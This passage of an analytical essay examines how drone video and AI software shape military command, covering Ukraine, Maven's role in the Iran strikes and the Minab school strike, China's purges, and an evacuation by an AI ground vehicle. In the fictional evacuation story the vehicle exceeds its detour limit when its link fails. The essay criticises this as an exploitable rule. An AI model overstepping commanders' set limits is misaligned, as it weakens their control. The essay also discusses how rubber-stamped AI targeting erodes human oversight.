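Conflicting orders of this kind would weaken a halt order. If the third commander had been trying to stop an attack, the Marine officer could have weighed that order against those of two other generals. An officer who receives too much direction may also stop listening. Singer recounts that during the 1975 attempt to rescue the American cargo ship *Mayaguez*, the commander on the scene got so many instructions from Washington that he turned off his radios. A radioed order to stop could not have reached him after that.

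These cases are anecdotes. Singer took the stories of the general with the bomb and the Marine with three orders from confidential interviews, and the misread video and Franks's outburst from published histories. He did not count how often generals intervened or how often they prevented a mistake by doing so, and an officer whom a general had helped would have had less reason to complain. The interviews do show that the problem existed in more than one war and at several levels. Four generals told a battalion commander in Iraq where to position his units in one battle, and a special operations captain had a brigadier general, four levels above him, placing individual soldiers by radio during a manhunt.

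Later testimony suggests that generals vary widely in how closely they control subordinates. An Army War College faculty member, quoted in Breaking Defense's 2017 article *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash*, had worked with four-star generals at both extremes. Some wanted the radio frequency of a platoon they were watching by drone, while another marked out an area and told his subordinates to work out what to do in it. The faculty member attributed the difference largely to personality. In the same article General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said that the Army habitually micromanaged and that subordinates should sometimes disobey a specific order to achieve its purpose. He also said that leaders who failed should be fired, which gives cautious officers a good reason to ask permission. But the complexity of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had given many junior leaders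 room for initiative, from calling in air support to negotiating with village elders.

After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli critics faulted senior field commanders for directing the fighting in front of plasma screens at command posts inside Israel while their soldiers were across the border. They objected more to the commanders' absence than to interference, so their complaint supports Singer's doubts about the view from a screen better than it supports his account of micromanagement.

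### Drone video in Ukraine

In Ukraine, commanders at every level on both sides can watch drone video. This access has moved some decisions up from the squad, often only as far as a company or battalion command post.

Russian infantry give the clearest example of soldiers directed by video. According to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study by the British defense research institute RUSI, Russian soldiers infiltrate Ukrainian lines in groups of two to five, carrying thermal sheeting to hide their body heat and radios hung around their necks. A command post follows each group by drone and guides it to its position. RUSI found that Russian attacks were inflicting more and more casualties in 2025 but were inefficient, because Russia undertrains its infantry and loses so many that units do not accumulate experience. Close direction suits soldiers with little training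 but gives them little practice in deciding for themselves, although RUSI attributes the inefficiency to poor training and disregard for soldiers' lives, not to remote guidance.

Ukrainian units usually watch their own infantry by drone from the company command post, so that the company can coordinate the troops' movement with jamming, air defense and artillery. On the ground, the leader of a seven-soldier section still directs its two teams. Ukrainian officers told RUSI that successful attacks by the better units cost about 5 percent of the force in favorable terrain and 10 percent in unfavorable terrain, against up to 50 percent in failed assaults that did not use those units' methods. These estimates compare successful attacks with failed ones and cover a whole method, in which the attackers first isolate the sector and wear down its defenders, so they are weak evidence about the effect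 of command by video. RUSI adds that heavy casualties are rare partly because commanders can halt these operations at any phase if conditions turn against them.

Ukrainian infantry have lost some of their independence. A junior lieutenant told The Kyiv Independent, in *Behind Ukraine's manpower crisis lies a bleak new battlefield reality for infantry* (2025), that soldiers in forward positions mainly keep quiet and spot targets for drones. But they also get more information than infantry used to. A Ukrainian officer told Kyiv Post that assault groups now commonly talk to drone crews, so soldiers can find out where the enemy is without leaving the trench.

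Early in 2024, a reporter visiting Ukraine's 1st Separate Assault Battalion saw a commander use the same technology to delegate. The Pulitzer Center's *Battling Under a Canopy of Drones* (2024) describes how this officer, call sign Perun and officially only a lieutenant, ran assaults from a basement with drone feeds and an 86-inch digital map. He planned to retake the settlement of Tabaivka by sending a small team around the Russians on foot in heavy snow, when drones could not fly. The junior lieutenant leading the twelve-man team wanted more soldiers. Perun called the idea stupid and explained why, but let him decide. The junior lieutenant kept the plan.

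Perun's superiors, meanwhile, could interfere by telephone alone, and they called every day to press him to start whatever the weather. The previous summer he had been ordered to attack similar ground at once, without proper reconnaissance, and eighteen soldiers from the battalion had died in a nine-hour firefight. Perun told the reporter that he smiled and ignored the calls, though the reporter thought it was less simple than he made it sound.

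Interference also came from the top of Ukraine's military. Kyrylenko and Romanenko's *Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* (June 2025) quotes a source in the defense forces who said that the General Staff was sending out coordinates for squad positions. Choosing those positions is at most a platoon commander's job. The source said that the orders threatened criminal liability for anyone who put the squad elsewhere. The article relies on anonymous sources. It does not mention drone video, so it is evidence of micromanagement but not of its cause.

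Many Ukrainian soldiers have another explanation, *radianshchyna*, or "Sovietness", their word for a culture of rigid orders and fear of reporting bad news. A battalion commander told The Kyiv Independent that when a unit loses a position, its superiors repeatedly order it to retake the position. He said that commanders without enough infantry commonly mark positions as held on the map when nobody is there. This is an extreme form of the misreporting that leads superiors to discount what subordinates tell them, and it persists despite the many cameras on the battlefield. Planning software that relied on such a map would assign artillery and reserves to support empty positions.

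Jamming pushes decisions back down the chain of command. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Ukraine's drone campaign partly to distributed command and control. Russian jamming is so common that Ukrainian operators must assume they may lose their links at critical moments in a mission.

### When attention stops being scarce

Singer pointed out that networks let generals watch nearly every action and make every small decision, but do not give them more time, so they eventually have to delegate. A general who spends two hours on each compound can deal with at most twelve a day, even without sleep. This limit protected junior leaders. A captain might suffer badly while a general was watching, but the general could not watch many captains at once, so most units made their own decisions by default.

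Suppose a brigade has 30 platoons and each needs a new decision every ten minutes. If the commander needs five minutes of video to understand a platoon's situation, he can direct two platoons, and the other 28 must decide for themselves. Now suppose software monitors all 30 feeds, summarizes each situation in a sentence and drafts the order. If the commander takes 20 seconds to read and approve each draft, he can direct all 30. But he does not understand any of them better than before, and his approval may become a formality.

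Developers have been working on parts of such a system for years. Singer described battle management software that suggested countermoves, drew up the logistics and wrote the orders. According to Matei and Reed, Ukraine's Avengers application detects enemy equipment by analyzing thousands of video streams at once.

The U.S. Army is testing a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control, which combines data on targets, intelligence, movement and supplies. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, Major C. Wayne Culbreth warns that a brigade staff with such tools can watch a company's drone feeds live and type instructions directly to the captain or even to a platoon leader. The brigade has 150 people to interpret what it sees, while the captain has an executive officer who is probably busy with supplies, a first sergeant who is moving casualties, and a radio operator. Culbreth fears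 that senior officers will become "general squad leaders". His warning is a prediction, since he offers no case of a Ukrainian brigade overriding a company like this.

AI also changes the motive for intervening. The general in Singer's interview had to choose to watch. When software shows a commander a drafted order for every platoon, doing nothing is also a choice, and the system will probably record it. If the platoon's own plan then fails, investigators can ask why the commander did not send the draft. The accountability that led the general to watch one compound would then extend to every platoon in the brigade, even for commanders who would prefer to delegate.

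Several officers express similar fears in research papers on AI and mission command whose summaries the U.S. Army has compiled. Captain Stephanie Albanese (2025) argues that mission command may seem unnecessary if senior commanders get the same information at the same time as their forward subordinates. Major Salvatore Corrado (2025) writes that senior leaders who watch data feeds feel compelled to step in when a subordinate's initiative departs even slightly from what they expected, and that constant oversight erodes trust and makes subordinates less ready to decide. These are student papers, and their claims are not based on experiments.

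Limits on senior commanders' attention also gave lieutenants practice, because on most days nobody senior was watching and they had to make decisions and deal with the results themselves. A lieutenant whose every move prompts a drafted order from above could finish a tour without making an important decision alone, and then have to make the first one when jamming cuts the link. McDermott expects an army that centralizes without developing subordinates' initiative to be paralyzed when its network fails.

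Control could also move above the generals, to political leaders. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that networks may turn the commander from a coach who guides a team into a chess player who moves the pieces. If strategic leaders can reach tactical units directly, the headquarters between them may disappear or be bypassed. The writer and former Marine Bing West told Singer that he expected a president to ask, before long, why there had to be 20 links in the chain of command. One advantage of a direct link is that a president could stop a unit without waiting for 20 headquarters to pass the order down, but the link would also make it easier to meddle in routine operations.

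### Can AI give subordinates more room?

Matei and Reed propose that AI return only short guidance to the front. They cite research which found that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. Software would organize raw reports and video into databases, and AI agents would search these for answers to the questions that the commander has marked as most important. Instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would get one message that the main supply route is closed, with a recommended alternative. The battalion commander would still make the decision.

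Their evidence that this strengthens mission command is thin. In a simulation by West Point students, AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. That speed would be just as useful to a general who wanted to direct the shot. The article's opening scene, in which a Ukrainian captain calmly requests a strike from an uncluttered display, is fictional, according to an endnote.

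Higher headquarters can see the whole battlefield, while tactical teams see only what they need to act quickly within the commander's intent. This spares a captain a flood of data, but it also weakens the usual case for delegation, which is that the unit knows something headquarters doesn't. If the captain's screen shows only an extract of what the brigade can see, the captain has lost part of that advantage, and a general who wants to intervene can claim, often correctly, to be better informed.

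How the filter decides what is relevant therefore matters. In the attack on Hill 210, a filter that looked for information about the captain's task would watch the hill and might leave out the machine guns at the farmhouse, while one that looked for threats to the bridge crossing would report them. Culbreth wants AI filters to work the second way, by testing each piece of information against the commander's intent. His example is a system that hides a neighboring unit's drone feed until something in it, such as enemy armor or a failed attack, puts the company's own mission at risk. He also wants the Army to judge new systems both by how fast they move data and by how many decisions they push onto a company commander. Culbreth develops AI tools for tactical commanders, so he has relevant experience but also a stake in the question.

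Filtering does not stop a senior officer from intervening. To address that more directly, Culbreth also proposes that the Army build its chosen levels of control into the software's permissions, so that a brigade could not easily send detailed instructions to a platoon. A general could still order someone to change the permissions, but would have to do so deliberately, and other people would notice. The restriction would need an exception for halt orders. Without one, a brigade trying to stop an attack would have to send the order through battalion and company while the platoons kept advancing.

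## How central direction with AI turns a plan into a script

Permission settings of the kind Culbreth proposes would change little in an air campaign, because headquarters fixes most of a crew's task in advance. Large raids are normally scripted, even when no commander is a micromanager, because their parts depend on each other so closely that a crew that improvises can endanger the rest.

### From target list to takeoff

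The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as choosing and ranking targets and matching a suitable response to each. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan, while dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late to be included and changes to planned targets.

Deliberate targets go through the air tasking cycle. The commander sets objectives. Intelligence staff identify targets that would serve those objectives and examine what each one is, what it does for the enemy and what surrounds it. Other specialists choose a weapon and an aircraft for each target. The air operations center writes these choices into an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours and gives crews their targets, times, weapons and tankers. Crews plan the details and fly the missions. Analysts then assess the damage, and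 their reports shape a later order. The cycle takes several days, so while crews fly one day's order, staff write the next day's and pick targets for the day after.

According to *Joint Air Operations Planning*, The Lightning Press' digest of joint doctrine, scheduled strikes by all the services should go on the same order so that aircraft stay out of each other's way and support each other. A hypothetical raid on a missile factory shows how tightly this ties the aircraft together.

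| Time | Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0150 | Jamming aircraft begin to blind the enemy's radars. They have fuel to stay until 0215 | An earlier refueling |
| 0200 | Cruise missiles destroy two radars and open a gap | A launch from ships an hour before |
| 0205 | Eight bombers enter the gap | The missile hits and the jamming |
| 0210 | The bombers strike the factory | Entering on time |
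| 0240 | The bombers refuel from a tanker | Leaving on time |
| 0300 | A second group refuels from the same tanker, on its way to another target | The bombers having finished |

Suppose that at 0205 the lead pilot sees cloud over the factory that will clear in 15 minutes. If only the factory mattered, the pilot should wait. But the bombers would then arrive at 0225, ten minutes after the jamming stops, and reach the tanker at 0255, just before the second group needs it. The captain at Hill 210 had only to warn the mortars and a neighboring company to switch to the farmhouse, but the pilot's delay would endanger people the pilot cannot see. A controller would see only that the aircraft was late.

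If each of the six steps has a 95 percent chance of happening on time, and the chances are independent, all six will happen on time about 74 percent of the time. For a chain of 24 such steps, the figure is only 29 percent. Planners can protect the chain with spare tankers and wider time windows, but a tanker on standby is not supporting another strike. Insisting on punctuality takes fewer resources. This kind of plan makes c, the loss from poor coordination in the earlier worked example, so large that delegation is rarely the better choice.

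The order allows some flexibility. In *The Tasking Cycle*, the U.S. Air Force says that requests need not arrive 72 to 96 hours ahead. Through dynamic targeting, aircraft can hit a target within minutes of the information arriving. But as long as a crew is in contact with a controller, changes usually come as new instructions from that controller, who can see the rest of the plan.

### Posen on the appeal of the preset offensive

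In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the American political scientist Barry Posen explained why armed forces tend to like plans of this kind. Militaries coordinate thousands of people by drilling them in standard procedures, which work best in situations they have rehearsed. Attacking first reduces uncertainty because the attacker can carry out its routines in the order it practiced them and disrupt the enemy's before they get going, while a defender has to improvise in response. Posen added that offensive plans also bring a military larger budgets and more independence from civilians, who find such plans harder to judge.

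Posen tested the argument on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, with mixed results. Britain's air force preferred bombers, as the theory predicts, until civilian ministers pushed it to invest in fighter defense. Contrary to the theory, the French army chose a defensive doctrine. Posen concluded that the international balance of power explained doctrine somewhat better than organizational habit did. So in his account, governments can overrule a military's preference, especially when they feel threatened.

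The preset offensive reflects that preference most fully. Its main drawback used to be the labor of preparing it, which software now reduces.

### The software in the chain

The Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project that started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the current version, which the software company Palantir builds. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target. An operator selects one, and an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the weapons that could hit it. The operator chooses a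 weapon, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Maven covers much of the rest of the cycle too. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can have it list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model during the Iran campaign. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude because Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

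According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), more than 100,000 people now use the system. CSIS cites an assessment of U.S. Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's AI office runs the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. According to MeriTalk, the project will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting, and people will supervise.

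Officials say people keep the decision to strike in both systems. But software now makes many of the choices that people used to make before that decision, including which objects an operator notices, which targets are at the top of the list and which weapons appear as options. An officer can reject an option but will seldom know what the software left out. Of the four arrangements, the Pentagon describes central human control with AI assistance, but if officers approve nearly everything, the arrangement works as central AI.

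In a test at Nellis Air Force Base described in War on the Rocks, an AI tool produced plans in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and evaluators rated 48 percent of their plans viable. But the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and one of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

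Fast planning could make a script easier to adjust when something goes wrong. When the lead pilot reports cloud, software might find another tanker and reschedule the second group before the delay does any harm. But a headquarters can also use that speed to schedule many more strikes, all competing for the same jammers and tankers, instead of building slack into the plan.

### The strikes on Iran

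The American and Israeli war against Iran began on February 28, 2026. U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). The total passed 5,500 targets by March 11 and reached about 13,000 after 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day.

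The White House's count of those targets fits Posen's account. It includes more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defense sites, the parts of a military that organize its response.

Cooper said in March that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders described the usual procedure. Central Command keeps a list of deliberate targets that the United States has compiled over decades, military lawyers scrutinize it, and people review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The former leaders did not describe how officers approved each of the first thousand strikes.

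One of those strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports that satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

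Officials have given different accounts of what AI contributed. In March they told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Officials familiar with the investigation later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's report and adds that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. No one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

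According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff that the old intelligence needed to be re-verified, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency."

These accounts are compatible. The false entry was older than Maven, and nothing in the reporting shows that software chose the school on its own. But a staff under orders to deliver an overwhelming first day had little time to check the entry again, and some of its members seem to have assumed that the software had already checked it. All of this rests on statements by anonymous officials. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

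By July, O'Connor reports, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, while Iran kept attacking American forces and the few tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The Air Force calls this failure "target servicing" and warns in its doctrine that it happens when staff choose targets without reference to the commander's objectives and just match whatever weapons they have to whatever targets they have.

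### When approval becomes a formality

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation even when it is demonstrably wrong. It cites research in which people accepted such recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, although the rate must depend heavily on the task and on how the tool presents its advice.

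The bias leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems when no warning appears. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff made the second mistake at Minab, taking the lack of a warning from Maven about the site as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

Even diligent reviewers can slip into approving everything the software lists. If 20 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all is right 98 percent of the time. A reviewer who checks carefully is slower, and nearly every check confirms what the software already showed. Unless someone later reports which entries were wrong, careful and careless reviewers will have the same record. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine gave it.

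Long target lists also leave less time to review each target. If 20 people each worked 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they could give each target a little over 14 minutes of work. Two thousand people could give each one 24 hours. Better software does not necessarily reduce the number of mistaken strikes, because if it halves the error rate while the number of strikes increases tenfold, mistaken strikes increase fivefold.

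Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has responded to this worry by noting that people working alone make mistakes too. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, he argues for teams in which the machine processes data quickly and a person supplies context and legal judgment. That is sensible as long as the person has time and information that the machine lacks. Someone who sees only the yellow box and the ranking can add very little. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It might catch an error like the one at Minab, but it might also give reviewers another reason to assume that the target has already been checked.

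U.S. Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. James Lacey thinks this requirement will soon be out of date. He predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that once AI matches people at every cognitive task, any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose. But his argument concerns future systems and decisive opening engagements. In Iran, the United States had a very fast opening and was still fighting nine months later, which suggests that it did not lack speed in striking targets.

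### China

China has stronger reasons than most countries to run a war from the center. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, and political commissars serve alongside its commanders. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI noted in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* that the PLA's own writings list among its weaknesses that lower-ranking officers cannot operate under uncertainty. Leaders who doubt their junior officers have an obvious reason to use software that tells those officers what to do.

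China's leaders have also removed many senior officers. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. They were the last men at the top with substantial operational experience. The party has since expelled both, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). Their removal left the commission with two members, Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

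In War on the Rocks, Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, compared the purge with what the PLA tells its officers about AI. Lim described a search of more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's official newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. In Lim's reading, the PLA is insisting that experienced commanders are irreplaceable while it is running out of them.

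Most of this increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI and command. Articles linking the two roughly tripled over the same years, while articles mentioning AI at all rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of AI articles affirming the commander's authority rose only slightly, from about 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent.

Lim sorted the articles by keywords and nearby phrases, not by reading each one, and says the counts show how often the newspaper uses certain language. The method cannot distinguish an argument from a stock phrase, and it will miss an article that makes the same point in other words. An official newspaper also cannot show what officers believe or how a command post would use AI in a war. The counts do establish which position the PLA is willing to authorize in public, year after year.

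It is harder to establish whether Xi means AI to stand in for officers he distrusts. Lim thinks the purges and the turn to AI both come from Xi's doubt about his army's competence. The Nellis article in War on the Rocks offers more direct evidence, reporting that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision aids partly as a way to compensate for weak officers. But American analysts told Breaking Defense that some Chinese military writings propose using AI to give frontline commanders more authority. Others describe it as a kind of chief of staff that offers the commander options. It is therefore plausible that Xi wants AI to replace officers he distrusts, but nobody has shown that this is policy.

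If this is the policy, the purges may undermine it. Rob Pierce, whom Lim cites, expects fear of visible failure to produce scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports. Those reports would then reach the planning software. tportal's *Nešto se čudno događa u vrhu kineske vojske*, a Croatian summary of Lim's article, presents as his central argument that the purges create the need for AI but can also produce data that mislead it. Ukrainian commanders who mark lost positions as held cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A plan built on false reports can look as precise as one built on true ones, and an officer who has seen colleagues disappear is unlikely to point out that the reports are false.

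### What central direction does well

Central direction can still be the right approach. Rubel's worry that one ship might waste missiles the fleet needs applies to any scarce weapon. For example, three bases might hold four long-range missiles each when sinking a well-defended ship takes ten. If one base fires two at a good local target, ten remain, which is just enough for the ship, but if a second base does the same, only eight remain. Only someone who can see all twelve missiles and both kinds of target can decide well how to use them.

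The other military argument for central direction is coordination. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that cyberattacks and missiles launched thousands of miles apart can converge on one target only if a higher headquarters coordinates them. Units with delegated authority can coordinate by talking to one another, as King's argument for shared understanding suggests, but they would struggle to schedule the actions of a submarine, a satellite and a bomber wing in different parts of the world.

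Governments also need to control the political aims of a war. Under Air Force doctrine, commanders must treat a target as sensitive if striking it could harm civilians beyond a national threshold or do political damage. Strikes that pass the threshold involve national authorities. A pilot can judge whether a bridge is in use, but not how destroying it would affect a negotiation. Central direction lets ministers set limits before an attack, although senior officers watching live video can abuse the same access to operations.

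Finally, a single list lets lawyers check targets in one place. Military experts told Semafor that Central Command would have taken the Minab site off its list if anyone had identified it as a school, and that one correction would have protected it from every unit. But because every unit uses the same list, a wrong entry endangers everyone at the site it describes. This matters most for weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missiles that hit the school. An infantry captain at the site might have seen the playground, but with a cruise missile, the last person able to notice the error is at a headquarters before launch.

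A central check therefore needs people with the time and authority to take a target off the list. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams before the war, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, cites reports that the military also uses AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal. Later, in a June memo, Cooper reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians and called fidelity to the law "the source of our legitimacy," according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). The memo sets the standard but does not extend a reviewer's time beyond 14 minutes.

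These advantages last only while the headquarters and its communication links survive. Kaushal suggests that planning software could let small forward command posts coordinate complex operations without a large staff, which would move some of the scheduling away from the central headquarters.

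## How AI agents receive and carry out a commander's intent

Planning software, whether it runs at a central headquarters or a forward post, writes orders for people to carry out. An AI agent can also receive and carry out orders itself. Under delegated AI, a drone or vehicle has to act as the captain at Hill 210 did. It has to start from the reason for the attack, find that the machine guns have moved, and go after them without waiting for a new order.

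Hepworth and colleagues follow one such mission from the first order to the end. The mission and the vehicle are fictional, so the account is not evidence that an agent would succeed, but it covers the main points at which a soldier and a machine might treat the commander's purpose differently.

### An evacuation by robot

A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, hits an armored vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Enemy air defenses rule out evacuation by air, and a rescue on foot would take more soldiers out of the ongoing battle. The commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle with an AI agent on board.

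In the story, the commander tells the vehicle aloud, in ordinary language, to save the soldier's life, stay under cover and avoid delay. A human driver would know from experience to go easy over potholes with a wounded soldier in the back and to keep out of the neighboring company's line of fire. With a machine, somebody has to supply that background in advance, and the army has spent months training, testing and certifying the software for this kind of mission. Language models make this easier because they accept orders in plain words and already contain a lot of general knowledge, including how to move a patient. They lack what the platoon learned last week, such as which bridge the drivers distrust, unless someone adds it. Researchers have also built formal languages for giving machines orders, including JSwarm, which borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language.

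Software can also help write the intent. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes an imagined AI adviser called Niner+ that checks a battlegroup commander's draft intent for logic and compares it with the orders from above. The article also describes the danger that, if the commander died after years of working with Niner+, a successor might defer to it by instinct, leaving the software in command in practice.

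The vehicle next turns the intent into possible routes. A direct route over open ground is fastest, but the enemy would probably see the vehicle and might then fire on the rest of the unit. A track under trees offers some cover, though debris may block it. A steep, narrow route hides the vehicle best but is slow and might exhaust its energy supply. For each route, the software estimates the travel time, the chance of detection, the energy use and the chance of a breakdown. The commander picks the track under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above the normal level. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

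A commander can predict a human driver's abilities better than an AI agent's, because someone who drives well under fire can presumably also read a map. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore cannot assume that an agent that does the hard part of a mission well will also manage the easy part, and has to check each kind of task separately.

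The vehicle repeats the mission, route and main limits back to the commander before it leaves. Human subordinates do this too, and it catches many misunderstandings because a captain who has misread an order usually reveals the mistake while explaining the plan. An accurate summary from an agent is weaker evidence of understanding. Restating an order is a different task from choosing what to do when the order no longer fits, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. The commander would learn more by asking about a situation the order doesn't cover, such as what the vehicle will do if a tree blocks the track and the radio fails. In the story, the commander doesn't ask, and both problems occur.

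The track is dry and the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, and sends a short message about the change. Then it comes to a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends the commander an update, but the message doesn't get through at first because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. Partway along, the message reaches the commander, who approves the change.

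On a one-hour drive, the limit allows three extra minutes, and the detour takes about four. Waiting in a dead zone for an answer could have delayed the casualty much longer, and a medic at the wheel would have gone around the tree without hesitating. Hepworth and colleagues count the vehicle's choice as disciplined initiative. But this is an easy case, because the vehicle exceeds the limit by about a minute and harms nobody. If the only detour crossed ground that the neighboring company was about to shell, a medic would see at once that staying off that ground matters in a way that the extra minute does not.

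An agent has to get that distinction from its training or from a rule. The rule in the story, that the vehicle relaxes its limits when communications fail, is a bad one to generalize. If a force's agents did this, an enemy could influence their behavior by jamming communications. Ordinary uncrewed aircraft avoid this problem by following a fixed set of approved actions when they lose their link. This is safer for everyone around them, but it would have left the casualty beside the fallen tree.

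### Which principles a machine can meet

In 2020 Robert Bunker, who taught at the U.S. Army War College, assessed armed robots against the Army's principles of mission command and doubted that they could meet most of them. According to AUSA, the Army's professional association, he wrote that machines lack morals and emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice." Hepworth and colleagues revisited his assessment in 2026.

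| Principle | Bunker's verdict, 2020 | Revised verdict, 2026 | What the machine would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | Grounds for the commander's confidence, but no trust in return |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | A working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Choices that fit the stated goals and limits |
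| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | A method of its own for reaching the stated result |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | Solutions to problems that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Estimates of the risk of each option |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed | Skill at the assigned task |

The four upgrades rely heavily on the evacuation story, whose writers chose to have the vehicle succeed. The upgrade for shared understanding is the hardest to accept, because Hepworth and colleagues call shared understanding an open research problem for mixed teams of people and machines. They note that researchers have measured it only in the humans, often with questionnaires, and have not defined what it would mean for the machine. Both verdicts on risk acceptance also seem generous. A machine can calculate a risk, but it has nothing of its own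 to lose. The principle mostly requires commanders to live with their subordinates' mistakes, and that remains the commander's job whether the subordinate is a person or a machine.

One paper keeps Bunker's "No" on mutual trust between soldiers and machines, and gives an example of how soldiers might forget it. An autonomous supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant unless told otherwise, because a quirk in its training makes it give extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers could easily conclude that the sergeant is its favorite human and start treating it like a military dog. A platoon that counted on the vehicle's loyalty would be surprised when someone new wore the beacon.

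Hepworth and colleagues use these verdicts to argue that governments should change what they ask of autonomous systems. Lawyers and diplomats have mostly asked for "meaningful human control". Definitions of it tend to require trained operators, a way to intervene in time, testing that makes the system predictable, and clear accountability. Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the intent and bounds beforehand and does not have to supervise throughout. Their best argument is that an enemy can attack the link that lets an operator intervene at any moment.

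But where that link is missing, a halt order cannot get through either. The scholar S. K. Devitt, who introduced the phrase in 2023, proposed that commanders write instructions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients write care directives for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves. These instructions could include the conditions under which the machine must stop.

### Agents in service and on trial

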